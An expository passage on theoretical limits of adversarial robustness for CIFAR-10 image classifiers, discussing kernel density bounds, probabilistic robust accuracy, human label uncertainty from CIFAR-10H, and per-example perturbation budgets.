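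For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which replaces each image with a small cloud of probability and adds up the clouds. Clouds of different classes can overlap even when no two images conflict, and the amount of overlap depends on the width the analyst chooses. 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions provide very little information about the density between them. The estimate therefore can't establish that the distribution contains conflicts that the sample lacks.

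Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, instead relax the requirement by counting an example as correct if the classifier labels it correctly and changes its answer on at most a share κ of the neighbourhood. They prove that the highest achievable accuracy rises with κ. With a cat at 0, a dog at 0.3 and a budget of 0.2, the two examples conflict, but a boundary at 0.15 leaves only an eighth of each neighbourhood on the wrong side, so both count as correct if κ is at least 12.5%.

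This standard suits random noise much better than a deliberate attacker. If two images in 3,072 dimensions are a fifth of the budget apart in ℓ2 distance, and a flat boundary lies halfway between them, less than one ten-millionth of each neighbourhood is on the wrong side. Both images would therefore count as correct at almost any κ above zero, although an attacker could easily make them identical.

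### Limits from human labels

A dataset with one label per image can also hide disagreement about the correct label. If 90% of people call a picture a cat and 10% call it a dog, we could enter it in the conflict graph as two examples at distance zero, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The lowest possible error on that picture would then be 10%, with or without an attacker.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, use such judgements from CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

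1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label)

An image's uncertainty is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label, 1 when another label is as popular as the official one, and 2 when everyone chooses the same different label. If an image's official label is "cat" and 70% of people call it a cat while 25% call it a dog, its uncertainty is 0.55.

More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. (Zhang and Evans also say that some 400 images score above 1.2, which can't be right if only about 200 score above 0.7.) Zhang and Sun answer the objection that real data are well separated by pointing out that people disagreed on more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. That is compatible with most images having low scores, because a single careless answer can make an image's labels disagree.

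Robust networks make more mistakes on uncertain images. The images that leading models misclassified had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. Zhang and Evans also let one robust network decline to answer on the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% on all images to 60.4% on the rest, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if every declined image had been an error. These figures imply that roughly 85% of the declined images were robust errors, about twice the rate for the whole test set.

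To turn this into a limit, Zhang and Evans considered classifiers that get at least 8% of unaltered images wrong and whose mistakes have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. An attacker succeeds on any image within the budget of a mistake, so they searched for the set of mistakes that meets both conditions and has the fewest images within that distance. For a budget of 8/255, they estimate that such a classifier can have at most about 82% robust accuracy. The estimated limit is 90% if the labels are ignored, and the best network at the time had 66% robust accuracy.

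The 82% figure is consistent with the zero minimum on the sampled images because, like other bounds that start from ordinary error, it doesn't apply to a classifier that makes fewer mistakes than it assumes. Even for the classifiers it covers, 82% isn't a proven limit, since the greedy search may have missed a better set of mistakes that would give a higher one.

The CIFAR-10H labels describe unaltered images, so they don't measure what people see after an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. If they are right, a classifier with no robust error on the training images at 8/255 would disagree with people about some altered versions of those images.

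### When the budget is the problem

A conflicting pair may show that the perturbation budget is too large, not that the task is impossible. If the budget lets an attacker turn a cat into something that looks exactly like a dog, we might not want the classifier to keep calling it a cat. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a single budget for all inputs is the wrong requirement.

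If at most 1% of the probability lies within a distance r of the most accurate classifier's boundary, that classifier's robust error is within one percentage point of the minimum at budget r. The most robust classifier's ordinary error is also within one point of the lowest possible. But for some perfectly separated distributions, raising the budget even slightly past the point where these guarantees hold provably makes the two classifiers disagree on half of the data.

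In the couples dataset, each a lies 0.1 from its own b. For any budget below 0.05, a classifier can have zero ordinary error and zero robust error. At 0.05, the minimum robust error similarly jumps to 50%, and a classifier that always answers "a" becomes one of the most robust, even though it mislabels half of the unaltered examples.

A fixed budget can also be too small for some parts of the data. Chowdhury and Urner describe four points in a plane, where the two lower points have one label and the two upper points have the other. The points on the left are at heights 0.9 and 1.1, and those on the right are at 0.9 and 2. The left-hand pair limits the budget to 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 satisfies that budget everywhere, but it passes within 0.1 of the lower point on the right, which is needlessly close because the classes there are 1.1 apart.

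Chowdhury and Urner's alternative gives each example its own budget, equal to a constant c times the distance to the nearest example with a different label. If c is below 1/2, no two examples conflict, because two differently labelled examples at distance d both have budgets below d/2 and their neighbourhoods can't meet. Chowdhury and Urner also use these neighbourhoods to generate extra training examples. They prove that nearest-neighbour classification still approaches zero ordinary error with enough such data, provided that each input has only one possible label.

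Budgets that vary by input remove conflicts by changing what we require of the classifier, but they don't limit what an attacker can do. If the budget represents a real capability, such as how much a forger can alter a document without detection, a conflict at that budget still means the attacker can cause an error. The case for varying the budget is stronger when the fixed budget is only a convention, as 8/255 largely is.

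On CIFAR-10, the proposal would mostly make the requirement stricter. Half the average ℓ2 distance to the nearest image of another class ranges from 4.1 to 5.5 across classes, about eight to eleven times the standard budget of 0.5. The best certified network in Dai and colleagues' comparison had an error of 80% at a budget of 2.
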